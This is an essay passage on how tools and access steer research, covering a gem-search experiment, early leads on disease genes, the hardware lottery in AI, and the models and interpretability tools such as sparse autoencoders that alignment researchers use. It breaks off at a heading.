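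The result also depends on the known project's value. With the other numbers unchanged, at least one searcher would explore if the project were worth less than about 5.5. If it were worth more than about 7.5, the group would earn more by settling for it than by starting with no information. A lead does the most harm in this model between those two values, where no one explores even though the group would earn more without the lead.

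### Searching for diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in a preregistered online experiment in December 2024, with participants from the University of Vienna's pool of student volunteers. In the main version, 120 people played 20 games each in groups of five. Each game had two periods and five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. In a typical game, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Sometimes the players saw what one mountain contained before they started.

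| Gem shown at the start | Hidden mountains explored | Games in which players found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Seeing a ruby lowered a group's earnings by about 5%. Groups that saw one earned about €4.80 more in the first period than groups that saw nothing, but about €8.00 less in the second, when the groups that saw nothing had usually found something better.

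Unlike anyone who studies real research, the experimenters knew where the diamonds were, so they could measure what the players had missed.

It is less clear why the players missed it. For the values used in the experiment, the model predicts that nobody who sees a ruby will explore, yet players explored almost half of the hidden mountains. In the games with a ruby, the most cautious quarter of players, who had avoided gambles in a separate test, were 13 percentage points less likely than the others to try an unknown mountain first. The least cautious quarter were 17 points more likely. Caution as well as free-riding may therefore have kept players on the ruby, but the model leaves caution out because it assumes that people care only about their average earnings. A version in which each group split its earnings equally would have removed the reason to free-ride and shown how much of the effect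 remained.

### Early leads on disease genes

To see whether real scientists behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues studied the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, in which people have very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. Much of the later research followed this lead, and scientists identified the real cause, a gene called ABCA1, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, though a similar number of papers were published on each disease.

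Two diseases could differ for many reasons, so the group examined thousands of diseases, using a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. They treated the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. For each disease, they took the highest-scoring gene that scientists had found before 2000, then checked whether scientists had found a breakthrough by 2019.

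Their abstract reports that diseases with a promising early target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases with weak early targets. This matches their result for diseases with more than 25 papers, where a promising early target also delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. In their main analysis, which covered 4,760 diseases with at least 10 papers each, the gap was 10.5 points and the delay was 1.7 years. When they included diseases with as few as six papers, the gap shrank to about 4 points, which could be chance. It also fell to about 2 points when they ended the early period in 1995 instead of 2000, or when they counted only the top 5% of scores as breakthroughs. The gap is always in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on choices like these.

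Some diseases may also have no high-value gene to find, in which case scientists lose nothing by concentrating on a medium-value one. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay was only about nine months and could again be due to chance.

#### Using mice to look for cause

Diseases with promising early leads may differ from the rest in other ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for something that affected which genes scientists studied first but not how important those genes were. Many human genes have a mouse counterpart that biologists can study more cheaply. Human genes with a counterpart appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than similar genes without one, and were about 27% more likely to have received attention before 2000.

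How convenient a gene is to study is unrelated to its importance for a particular disease. If many of the convenient genes happen to be of medium value for a disease, scientists are likely to find a medium-value gene early by chance. For Tangier disease, 7 of the 27 candidate genes with mouse counterparts were of medium value, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Economists call such a source of chance variation an instrument.

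By this method, an early medium-value gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delayed it by about 16 years. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones, because the comparison group now included diseases that had already had a breakthrough by 2000, as well as those with only weak leads.

Another weakness of the instrument is that the share of medium-value genes comes from scores calculated in 2020, after most of the discoveries. Once scientists have found high-value genes for a disease, medium-value genes make up a smaller share, so a low share may partly result from the breakthrough it is meant to predict. Evidence from mice also raises a gene's score. The mouse genes therefore support the causal claim less firmly than the size of the estimate suggests.

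There is better evidence that a good lead narrows research. Hoelzemann and colleagues followed each disease year by year and found that the number of new genes per paper, which had not been falling before, fell by about 24% of its average after the first medium-value gene. After a high-value gene it fell by about 35%, as one would expect if scientists had found what they were looking for. It is harder to show that scientists who narrowed their search after a medium-value gene missed something better.

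#### What competition changed

Free-riding should matter less if latecomers earn less than the first person to choose a project. In science, latecomers usually lose little. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

In another version of the mountain game, only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it. Seeing a ruby still reduced exploration, but by 20 percentage points instead of 39, and it no longer clearly reduced earnings. Players were 24 points less likely to find a diamond, though that result is uncertain. In the most competitive version, only the first player to choose a mountain earned anything from it, and seeing a ruby made no difference to exploration. But with five players and five mountains, players had to spread out regardless of what they knew.

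The results for real diseases are less clear. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium-value early gene reduced the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points. Among the quarter with the most, the estimated reduction was 4 points and could be due to chance, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be just as large as in the first group. The estimated delays were also almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. Competition can also lead scientists to rush, so more of it would not necessarily improve research.

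### When access broadens research and when it narrows it

Whether a tool broadens research depends partly on which projects' costs it lowers. In the example with five searchers, trying something new costs 2.4 and brings the explorer 1.8, so a tool that lowered the cost of every untried project by more than 0.6 would lead somebody to explore. A tool that lowered the cost of only the known project would give everyone another reason to stay with it. Satellite images and engineered mice are closer to the first kind of tool, while a chemical probe that acts on a single protein is closer to the second.

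Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", projects that provide data across a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project. But the studies of neglected genes found that biologists who measure nearly every gene at once still tend to follow up the familiar ones. To broaden research, funders may also have to make follow-up work cheaper.

The effect of access also depends on who gets it. Insiders broadened their work only a little after the Kinect appeared, while the new users of Landsat images brought questions from places that established users had neglected. Newcomers are less likely to add variety if they take their questions as well as their tools from suppliers, as many laboratories did when they ordered oncogene probes. Newcomers may also need help, because a cheap sensor is of little use to an archaeologist who doesn't know what it can measure. That may be why generalists were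 so important in bringing in outsiders.

The searchers in the example have only one period to benefit from a discovery. If they had two, the expected gain from exploring would double to 3.6, more than the cost of 2.4, and at least one of them would try something new. Short grants could therefore strengthen the streetlight effect even if everyone has the same tools and information.

None of the natural experiments shows what the newcomers would have done otherwise. A field that publishes three times as many papers will usually cover more topics, but some of its authors will have come from other fields. The researcher who began to study infant seizures might have answered a question about sound instead, and the Kinect study could not account for that lost work.

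## Whether computer hardware decides which AI ideas succeed

Scientists and historians have long disagreed about whether new tools or new ideas do more to change science. Kuhn concentrated on ideas and, as *Goethe Was Right* notes, acknowledged in the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that he had said nothing about "the role of technological advance". He thought technology could affect when a crisis came and which new theories were available, but that considering it would not change his main theses. The historian Peter Galison gave tools a much larger part. According to a review in Harvard Magazine, his book *Image and Logic* treats instrument-building as a separate strand of science, equal to theory and experiment. In *Trading Zone*, Galison described the book as an attempt to show how partial a theory-centred view of physics must be.

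The physicist Freeman Dyson compared Kuhn and Galison and mostly sided with Galison. He counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years, but only seven driven by concepts. Freud's was one of the seven, so the total depends partly on one's opinion of Freud. But Dyson also wrote that "both pictures are true and neither is complete", in a passage quoted in the blog post *kuhn and galison* (2019).

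The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, discussing Dyson's view in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggested that tools matter most where the subject is too complicated for theory to predict much. For example, quantum mechanics can in principle give the structure of a molecule, but chemists have learned most structures from X-rays and magnetic resonance. AI research is similar, because researchers usually have to train a new kind of network to find out how good it is, and they need computers that can run it at a reasonable cost.

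### Hooker's argument

Sara Hooker was working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, when she wrote about this problem in her own field. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued from three premises:

1. An AI idea needs suitable hardware and software before anyone can show that it works. A good idea that lacks either will look like a bad one.
2. AI researchers can rarely change the hardware. A new generation of chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so researchers work around the chips they can get.
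3. Chip makers design for established commercial uses, because a new chip makes economic sense only if its use will last more than three years.

If all three premises are true, ideas that suit existing chips will succeed more often than equally good ideas that don't, and a worse idea will sometimes beat a better one. But the premises don't identify any particular idea that lost unfairly, so Hooker turned to history. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making the components precisely enough. Other people had to rediscover his main concepts a century later, when they had the electronics to show that they worked.

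Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI.

### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, unit i computes

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

and then applies a simple function to the sum. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications. Computers handle them, usually for many examples at once, as one large operation called matrix multiplication. No multiplication has to wait for the result of another, so a machine with enough calculating units could do them all at the same time.

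The main chip in an ordinary computer, the central processing unit or CPU, can't take much advantage of this. It is good at carrying out long, varied sequences of instructions, mostly one after another. It also fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, so with millions of weights to fetch, it spends much of its time waiting.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, draws the images in video games. It has to do the same simple calculation for a huge number of pixels, so it has many small calculating units that work at the same time. If one chip does a single multiplication at a time and another does 1,000, a training run that takes a day on the second chip will take more than two and a half years on the first. A student with the faster chip can try a new design every day, rather than what may be only one over the length of a research grant.

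The advantage of having 1,000 calculating units disappears if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, because 999 of them are then idle. Some promising kinds of neural network calculate step by step like this.

In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. Hooker illustrates the difference this made with a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. She writes that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. That team's own paper describes three machines with four GPUs each, and each GPU contains many small processors, so the contrast is less extreme than it looks. But a university laboratory could afford three such machines, and very few could have paid for 16,000 cores.

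### How long the field waited

Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network. According to Hooker, researchers invented it in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They designed deep networks for images in 1982 and first trained such networks with backpropagation in 1989. Image recognition improved sharply in 2011 and 2012, when researchers trained deeper networks on GPUs.

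The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. From 1963 to 2012 is almost half a century, but from 1989 it is 23 years. The shorter figure seems fairer, because before 1989 nobody had put the main parts together and a faster chip would not have done it for them. (Hooker's dates need some care in general. Her text puts Gordon Moore's famous article on the growth of computer chips in 1969, though she cites it as 1965, which is correct.)

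Hooker also writes that it wasn't possible to train networks with many layers on CPUs, but her own example contradicts this. Google did it in 2012 with 16,000 cores, though this was far too expensive for most people. Besides affordable hardware, researchers lacked a very large public collection of labelled photographs until ImageNet appeared in 2009, and Hooker stresses that an idea can fail for lack of any one ingredient.

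The evidence is weaker in one way than that from the studies of mice and satellite images, because GPUs became available to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. But the mechanism is much clearer. Anyone can count the multiplications and time them on both kinds of chip, and it is hard to believe that a field could progress normally when its experiments took hundreds of times too long.

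Essays from the 1980s argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines, and engineers built several specialized chips for them in the 1990s. Those chips had too few customers to survive. Ordinary CPUs also became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so a specialized chip could be out of date before it had earned back its cost. GPUs avoided this problem because people who played video games had already paid for them.

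Hooker calls this a fluke, and in part it was, much like the Kinect's later use as a research instrument. But Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind point out on the blog Computer Architecture Today that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, had deliberately made its graphics chips programmable. If the chips had only been able to draw pixels, researchers could not have used them this way so easily.

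Neural networks eventually succeeded, so the case mainly shows that hardware affects when an idea succeeds, which Kuhn granted. A 23-year delay is still serious, particularly for a researcher whose career falls within it.

### Languages and libraries

Hooker applies the same argument to software. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as facts and rules for the computer to apply. Their favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were good for logic but awkward for neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master at least one of these languages, while most people building neural networks worked in lower-level languages and wrote much of the code themselves. Convenient software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

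Hooker concludes that symbolic AI's long popularity cannot be separated from how well it fitted the available software and machines. That is probably true, but John McCarthy designed LISP in the late 1950s for research on symbolic AI, so the idea came before the tool. Once the language, textbooks and trained students existed, they made symbolic problems easier to take up, much as Fujimura's standardized package did for oncogene research.

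Today most researchers use one of a few free software libraries, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. These contain thousands of ready-made functions for building and training networks, and the researcher rarely has to know how a chip carries them out.

### What happens when code moves to another chip

Some companies now make chips specifically for neural networks, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Hooker worries that these chips make unusual ideas relatively more expensive to pursue, because they speed up the operations in popular networks and little else.

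She and several colleagues later measured part of this problem in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well the three libraries worked on both GPUs and TPUs. They chose about 65 functions from each library, the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest, and ran short tests of each function on both chips. They counted a function as failing if any of its tests would not run.

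| Library | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Even the functions that ran were often slow. On the TPU, 81.4% of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. A function for sorting numbers went from a sixth of a millisecond to almost a second, about 6,000 times as long, while the standard operation of image networks took only about one and a half times as long. Even among the 20 most used PyTorch functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

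The most extreme slowdowns are probably larger than those researchers would see in practice. Mince and colleagues note that they timed simple functions that finish quickly, whereas training a network takes a long time. Delays such as preparing the code for the chip can take up most of a test that lasts a fraction of a second but add little to a run that lasts a week. The tests also used library versions that are now several years old.

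JAX, which its developers designed with TPUs in mind, ran almost perfectly on both chips, and 91.8% of its functions were faster on the TPU. Much of PyTorch's trouble on the TPU therefore came from its software rather than the chip's limits. Even so, a researcher with a TPU and a year's worth of PyTorch code would need time to rewrite it for JAX.

Software is easier to fix than a chip, and AI is making it easier still. Writing PyTorch functions used to be a large engineering job for every new chip. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that used AI models to write them for the company's own chip. The system wrote a function, tested it on the chip, gave the errors back to the model and tried again. It produced working versions of 481 of the 568 functions attempted (84.7%), which together passed more than 20,000 tests.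 A pass through the whole set took a few hours.

The system checked whether functions gave correct answers but didn't try to make them fast, so it deals with failures more than slowdowns. It also worked from a list of existing PyTorch functions, and an unusual idea may need one that isn't on the list. Still, Hooker's second premise is weaker if a small group can get its software running on an unfamiliar chip overnight.

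None of these measurements shows that a good idea failed. Mince and colleagues measured how hard it is to move existing code, which can be difficult even if nobody wanted to move it.

### Were capsule networks unlucky?

Hooker's modern example concerns a particular idea, the capsule network. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two colleagues introduced a working version for recognising images. It groups units into capsules, each of which is meant to represent one object or part of an object, such as a nose, along with its position and angle. A procedure called routing then works out which parts belong to which whole. Hinton and his colleagues hoped such a network would recognise a face from a new viewpoint more easily than existing networks did.

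Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argued that engineers kept improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. They had met this problem in their research on capsule networks, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Fast code for those chips depends on a few routines hand-tuned by specialists, and capsule networks needed operations that had no such routine.

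None of the ways around this worked well. Barham and Isard tried software that searches for fast routines automatically. For an ordinary image operation, the routine it found after an hour was still eight times slower than it should have been. Another search beat a hand-written routine after about 17 minutes, but it covered only one of the many operations in a full network. The easiest and fastest solution was to build the capsule operations out of standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

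Capsule networks never became a serious rival to standard image networks, and later research suggests an explanation other than the hardware lottery. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained capsule networks of 121 different designs. They found that the routing, which was supposed to assemble different parts into different wholes for each image, hardly changed from one image to the next. Many capsules also became inactive during training because the signals that should have adjusted their weights had almost vanished. In one typical network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer.

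These faults would be there on any chip. Gu et al. (2021), in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, also found that the routing could make capsule networks less robust, although it was meant to be one of their main strengths. When they added the parts that did help to an ordinary image network, it became more robust than the capsule network.

The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the literature labelled 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best standard networks reached about 90%. This comparison is less fair than the others, because many people had spent years improving the standard networks on chips that suited them. The faults also belong to one way of building a capsule network, and researchers might have found a better way if their experiments had run faster.

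Hooker used capsule networks to show that trying an unusual idea takes a lot of resources, and Barham and Isard support her on that. She did not claim that capsule networks were better. The example also shows that people can easily mistake a bad fit with the hardware for the reason an idea failed, when the idea had other problems that nobody had yet noticed.

### Finding out what would have happened

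To claim that an idea lost a hardware lottery, one has to show that it would have won on different hardware, which Hooker admits is hard to model. Neural networks are a convincing case because they eventually got the right chips and visibly succeeded. An idea that never gets the right chips leaves no such evidence. A list of past losers will therefore contain only ideas that later recovered, and it can't show how many others there were or whether any of them were good.

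Researchers could run competing designs on several kinds of chip, but they seldom do, mostly because of the cost. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reports tests of some 20 proposed improvements to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of them did not help in models with one to three billion weights, although their inventors had reported gains. To check that the choice of chip had not distorted the results, the researchers retrained the unmodified model on a second kind of chip, also made for neural networks. They did not retrain the modified models, because that would have cost about as much as the original experiment.

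Their main result also gives an ordinary reason why one design can dominate for years. If most proposed improvements fail even on the usual chips, we don't need hardware to explain why a rival design failed.

### Which came first, the chip or the idea?

A close fit between a popular idea and the available chips doesn't show that the chips made it popular. Google built TPUs because neural networks were already useful, and the fit today is partly a result of that success. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which hardware favours certain methods, those methods come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. This loop could increase a small early advantage or a large and well-deserved one.

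Researchers also change their ideas to suit the chips. Lavin (2024) measured how much of a GPU's maximum speed different image networks used. EfficientNet, a well-known network that needs relatively few calculations, used only 5% to 8%. Lavin then designed a network and matching low-level code for the chip, and reached 47% to 55%. An idea that runs badly in its first version may therefore need rewriting more than it needs new hardware, though someone has to believe in it enough to rewrite it.

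The most fundamental reply is that running well on cheap hardware is a real merit. If one method is slightly better per calculation but another allows a hundred times more calculations for the same money, the second is better for nearly every practical purpose. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg connect this reply with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's view that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the long run. They write that, on that view, deep learning "won fair and square".

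The strength of this reply depends on which feature of the chips is at issue. For about twenty years, engineers have found it much easier to add calculating units to a chip than to make each one faster, so a method that can use many units at once would have had an advantage on almost any fast machine they were likely to build. It is more of a historical accident that chips run large matrix multiplications especially well, and a method held back only by that was more plausibly unlucky.

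*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) defends a more modest version of Hooker's thesis. It argues that the hardware lottery made some designs cheap and convenient enough to run that they dominated research, but did not prove that the alternatives to the Transformer were superior. This is easier to support than the claim that better ideas lost. If it is right, the alternatives have been tested less than their results so far would suggest.

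### A second chance for recurrent networks

The Transformer's main predecessor has recently had some of that testing. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. If hₜ is the memory after word t and xₜ is the word itself, then

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

A recurrent network can't process the thousandth word until it has finished the 999th, so most of a GPU sits idle during training. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention to compare each word directly with the others, and during training it can do this for all the words at once. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, but GPUs do them so efficiently that Transformers were still much faster to train. Recurrent networks soon fell out of favour for language. Hardware clearly played a part, but it was an open question whether recurrent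 networks were also worse for reasons unrelated to hardware.

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train them in parallel. Their method first guesses the memory after every word. It checks each guess against the one before it, using the equation above, and then corrects all the guesses together by Newton's method, a standard technique for solving equations. Each round of corrections is a chain of simple linear steps, which a computer can shorten by combining neighbouring steps in pairs. A text of 1,000 words then needs about ten stages per round instead of 1,000. Three rounds were enough in all their tests, and training calculations ran up to 665 times faster than when done one word at a time.

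The Apple group used this method to train two classic kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM of 1997 and the GRU of 2014, with about seven billion weights each. They compared these with a Transformer and with Mamba2, a newer relative of the recurrent network, at about the same size. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is lower for better models. Mamba2 scored 8.62, the LSTM 9.16, the GRU 9.19 and the Transformer 9.55. A separate test used small versions of the models to determine whether a sequence contained an odd or an even number of ones. The LSTM and GRU were always right, while the Transformer and Mamba2 did little better than guessing.

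This experiment is probably about as close as anyone will get to rerunning history, and the old idea did well. But Danieli and colleagues first had to simplify the networks so that each part of the memory develops separately, because the parallel method would otherwise have needed far too much computing. They also borrowed other components from the Transformer and Mamba. Because of these changes, the experiment can't show how the original networks would have done on a chip that suited them. Seven billion weights is also small by current standards. Still, the experiment does show that researchers gave up on recurrence for language before they had tried it at anything like this size.

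In the case of Mamba2, hardware changed an idea but did not eliminate it. Its inventors got around the same obstacle by restricting the memory update to a linear formula, which computers can already run in parallel. Danieli and colleagues think this restriction limits what such models can compute and is "dictated by necessity rather than choice".

Recurrent networks also have a weakness that better chips will not remove. Their memory stays the same size however long the text is, so models that rely on it entirely can struggle to retrieve a specific detail from far back, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. Attention can go back to the original words. Many developers now combine the two in hybrid models, in which a few layers use full attention and the rest use a method that needs less computation.

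*Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that hybrids consistently outperformed models with full attention in every layer when both had the same computing budget for training. In the larger of its two models, seven of every eight layers used a form of attention that needs less computation. Qwen3.5, a widely used family of Chinese models, has three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as other models in which a minority of layers use full attention, though in some models the remaining layers use only nearby words and have no recurrent memory. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) also describes hybrids as increasingly common.

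An idea that had gone out of fashion for language returned within about a decade, on essentially the same kind of hardware that had put it at a disadvantage. That counts against the stronger fear that a hardware lottery locks a field into one design. The Transformer dominated partly because it was convenient, but its dominance was not permanent. The hybrids still use attention because it does something the alternatives do poorly.

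However, the recurrent networks came back only after people had worked out how to run them on GPUs, and they also had the support of large companies. Researchers with more unusual ideas are adapting them to GPUs from the start. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a design in which each part of the network responds only to its neighbours, and predicts that future chips will favour it. For now, its inventors have kept it as a standard image network so that they can train it on a GPU.

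## Open-weight models and shared tools in alignment research

Most alignment researchers can rent the same chips, but they don't all have access to the internals of the same models. An open-weight release can therefore make a problem doable for thousands of people in one day. If availability affects problem choice, the models researchers study and the questions they ask about them should reflect it.

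### Which models appear in papers

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) identified the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. They compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. GPT-4, the leading model when it came out in March 2023, scored about 86%.

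At first, researchers had few more capable models whose internals they could examine. But they continued to study weaker models after developers had released better ones, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the engineering was part of the reason. A well-equipped laboratory can study a model with 70 billion weights, but one with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of memory at two bytes per weight, so researchers have to spread it across several machines and adapt their experiment.

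Researchers may also prefer small models because their inner workings are easier to understand, or because others have already studied them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights. Interpretability researchers have studied it extensively, though it may work quite differently inside from larger models. A small Qwen-2.5 model that performed well for its size had been studied much less. Each group that runs the benchmark learns a little more about GPT-2, making it more useful to the next group, as happened with the fruit fly.

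In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked at AI research in general and identified 258 papers that needed a model's weights, mostly those of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In about 67% of these papers, researchers fine-tuned a model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, and in 27% they examined its internals. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send text and read the replies. The comparison shows what researchers can do with weights, but not whether the weights led them to their questions, because Miller and colleagues selected the first group of papers for needing weights.

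*Modelpedia* (2026) is a catalogue of 1,026 findings about existing models, which an AI model extracted from papers at a leading conference in 2024 and 2025. Language models from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families were studied most. Hardly any findings about closed models came from changing something inside the model and observing the effect. But the catalogue leaves out models that researchers trained themselves, so it omits most of the deliberately faulty models used in alignment research. Its search also favoured papers that mentioned well-known models such as Llama 3.

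The closest thing to a count of which models safety researchers use is a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*. It covers 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. Of the 330 with usable information about models, 64.2% used both open and closed models, 25.8% used only open ones, and 10% used only closed ones. Among highly cited papers, 12.9% used only open models, half the overall share.

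An AI model also judged how much each contribution had depended on the leading models of its time. Of the 477 contributions it could score, 64.4% had a main result that was established without any model or with one less capable than the leading models. Stronger models had helped with another 32.9% and had been necessary for the remaining 2.7%. In interpretability, 86.5% of contributions had used no model or a less capable one for their main result. These labels are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with five, and the other five differed from the analyst's judgment by one level.

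A bigger problem is that the analysis covers only finished work. If a researcher wanted to study the internals of a leading model but couldn't, and studied GPT-2 instead, the paper would count as one that didn't need a leading model. The low figure could therefore mean that access rarely matters, or that researchers without it choose other questions.

None of these counts tracks the size of the models studied in alignment papers year by year up to 2026. The best evidence that researchers study models far behind the leading models is the survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which covers only interpretability and ends in 2024.

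### Borrowing a large model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also built two tools to make large models easier to study. NNsight is free software for writing experiments on a model's internals. NDIF is a shared computing service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs the experiments people send to it. In one example, a researcher increases the activation of three units in a Llama model, which changes its output from "truth" to "lie". The experiment takes three lines of code, and one extra setting runs it on NDIF. The researcher doesn't have to own the machines or know how the model is spread across them.

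A service like this lowers the cost of many experiments at once, as the cheaper satellite images did. But the survey of 184 papers mostly covers the period before the service existed, so it can't show whether researchers moved to larger models once the service gave them access.

Other shared software has also made models easier to use. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), the free transformers package lets researchers use the same code to run, analyse and train models of many designs. Tools for looking inside models can take longer to support new designs. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool for examining individual units because earlier tools concentrated on older models. In newer models, two signals control each unit and either can be positive or negative, so a researcher has four combinations to interpret. Until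 someone writes software for this, researchers will find it easier to keep studying older models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best candidate for a standardized package in alignment research is the sparse autoencoder, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features. It became popular together with a theory about why individual neurons are hard to understand.

Researchers had noticed that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The theory of superposition explains this by saying that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can store three concepts by giving each a direction in a plane, 120° apart:

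A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

The first neuron now responds to all three concepts and looks meaningless by itself. But later layers can still measure how strongly B is present by multiplying the two neurons' values by B's coordinates and adding the results. They can score A and C the same way, using those concepts' coordinates. If only B is present, B scores 1 and the others score −½, and the network can discard negative scores. If B and C are present together, each scores only ½. This method works well as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case in a piece of text.

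If superposition is correct, researchers have to find the directions before they can read the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to do this. It takes the list x of neuron values and computes a longer list f of feature strengths, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

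‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and try to name it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. Interest rose in October 2023, when Anthropic (2023) applied it to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found thousands of features, many of them easy to interpret. An outside researcher soon published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, with training code, some trained autoencoders and a tutorial.

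Training autoencoders for a larger model still took a lot of compute. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, which together have over 30 million features. Training the set took about 15% as much compute as training the Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights. One of the smaller autoencoders is about 300 megabytes, so a student could download it and start looking at features the same afternoon.

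#### A package like the oncogene's?

Much of this matches Fujimura's description. Superposition gave researchers a reason to look for features, and the autoencoder gave them a standard procedure. Tutorials and ready-trained sets served the same purpose as the cloning manual and mail-order probes had for biologists. In a review of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper, a researcher wrote that sparse autoencoders had "significantly shaped the research of the field (including my own work)". The reviewer credited the paper partly for its rigorous early evidence, so ease of use was not the only attraction. It is hard to say how large this bandwagon was, however, without a count of people who changed subjects.

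Unlike the oncogene package, this one was at first less convenient than what it replaced. Neurons come with every open-weight model, but someone has to train an autoencoder. Researchers who switched to autoencoders in 2023 did so because they thought neurons were the wrong material to study. Convenience can explain why the method spread after Gemma Scope, but it doesn't explain well why researchers first adopted it.

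Doubts about autoencoders appeared early. In July 2024, Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace one layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In March 2025, eight months after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, its interpretability team reported that simple classifiers had beaten autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

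#### Back to neurons

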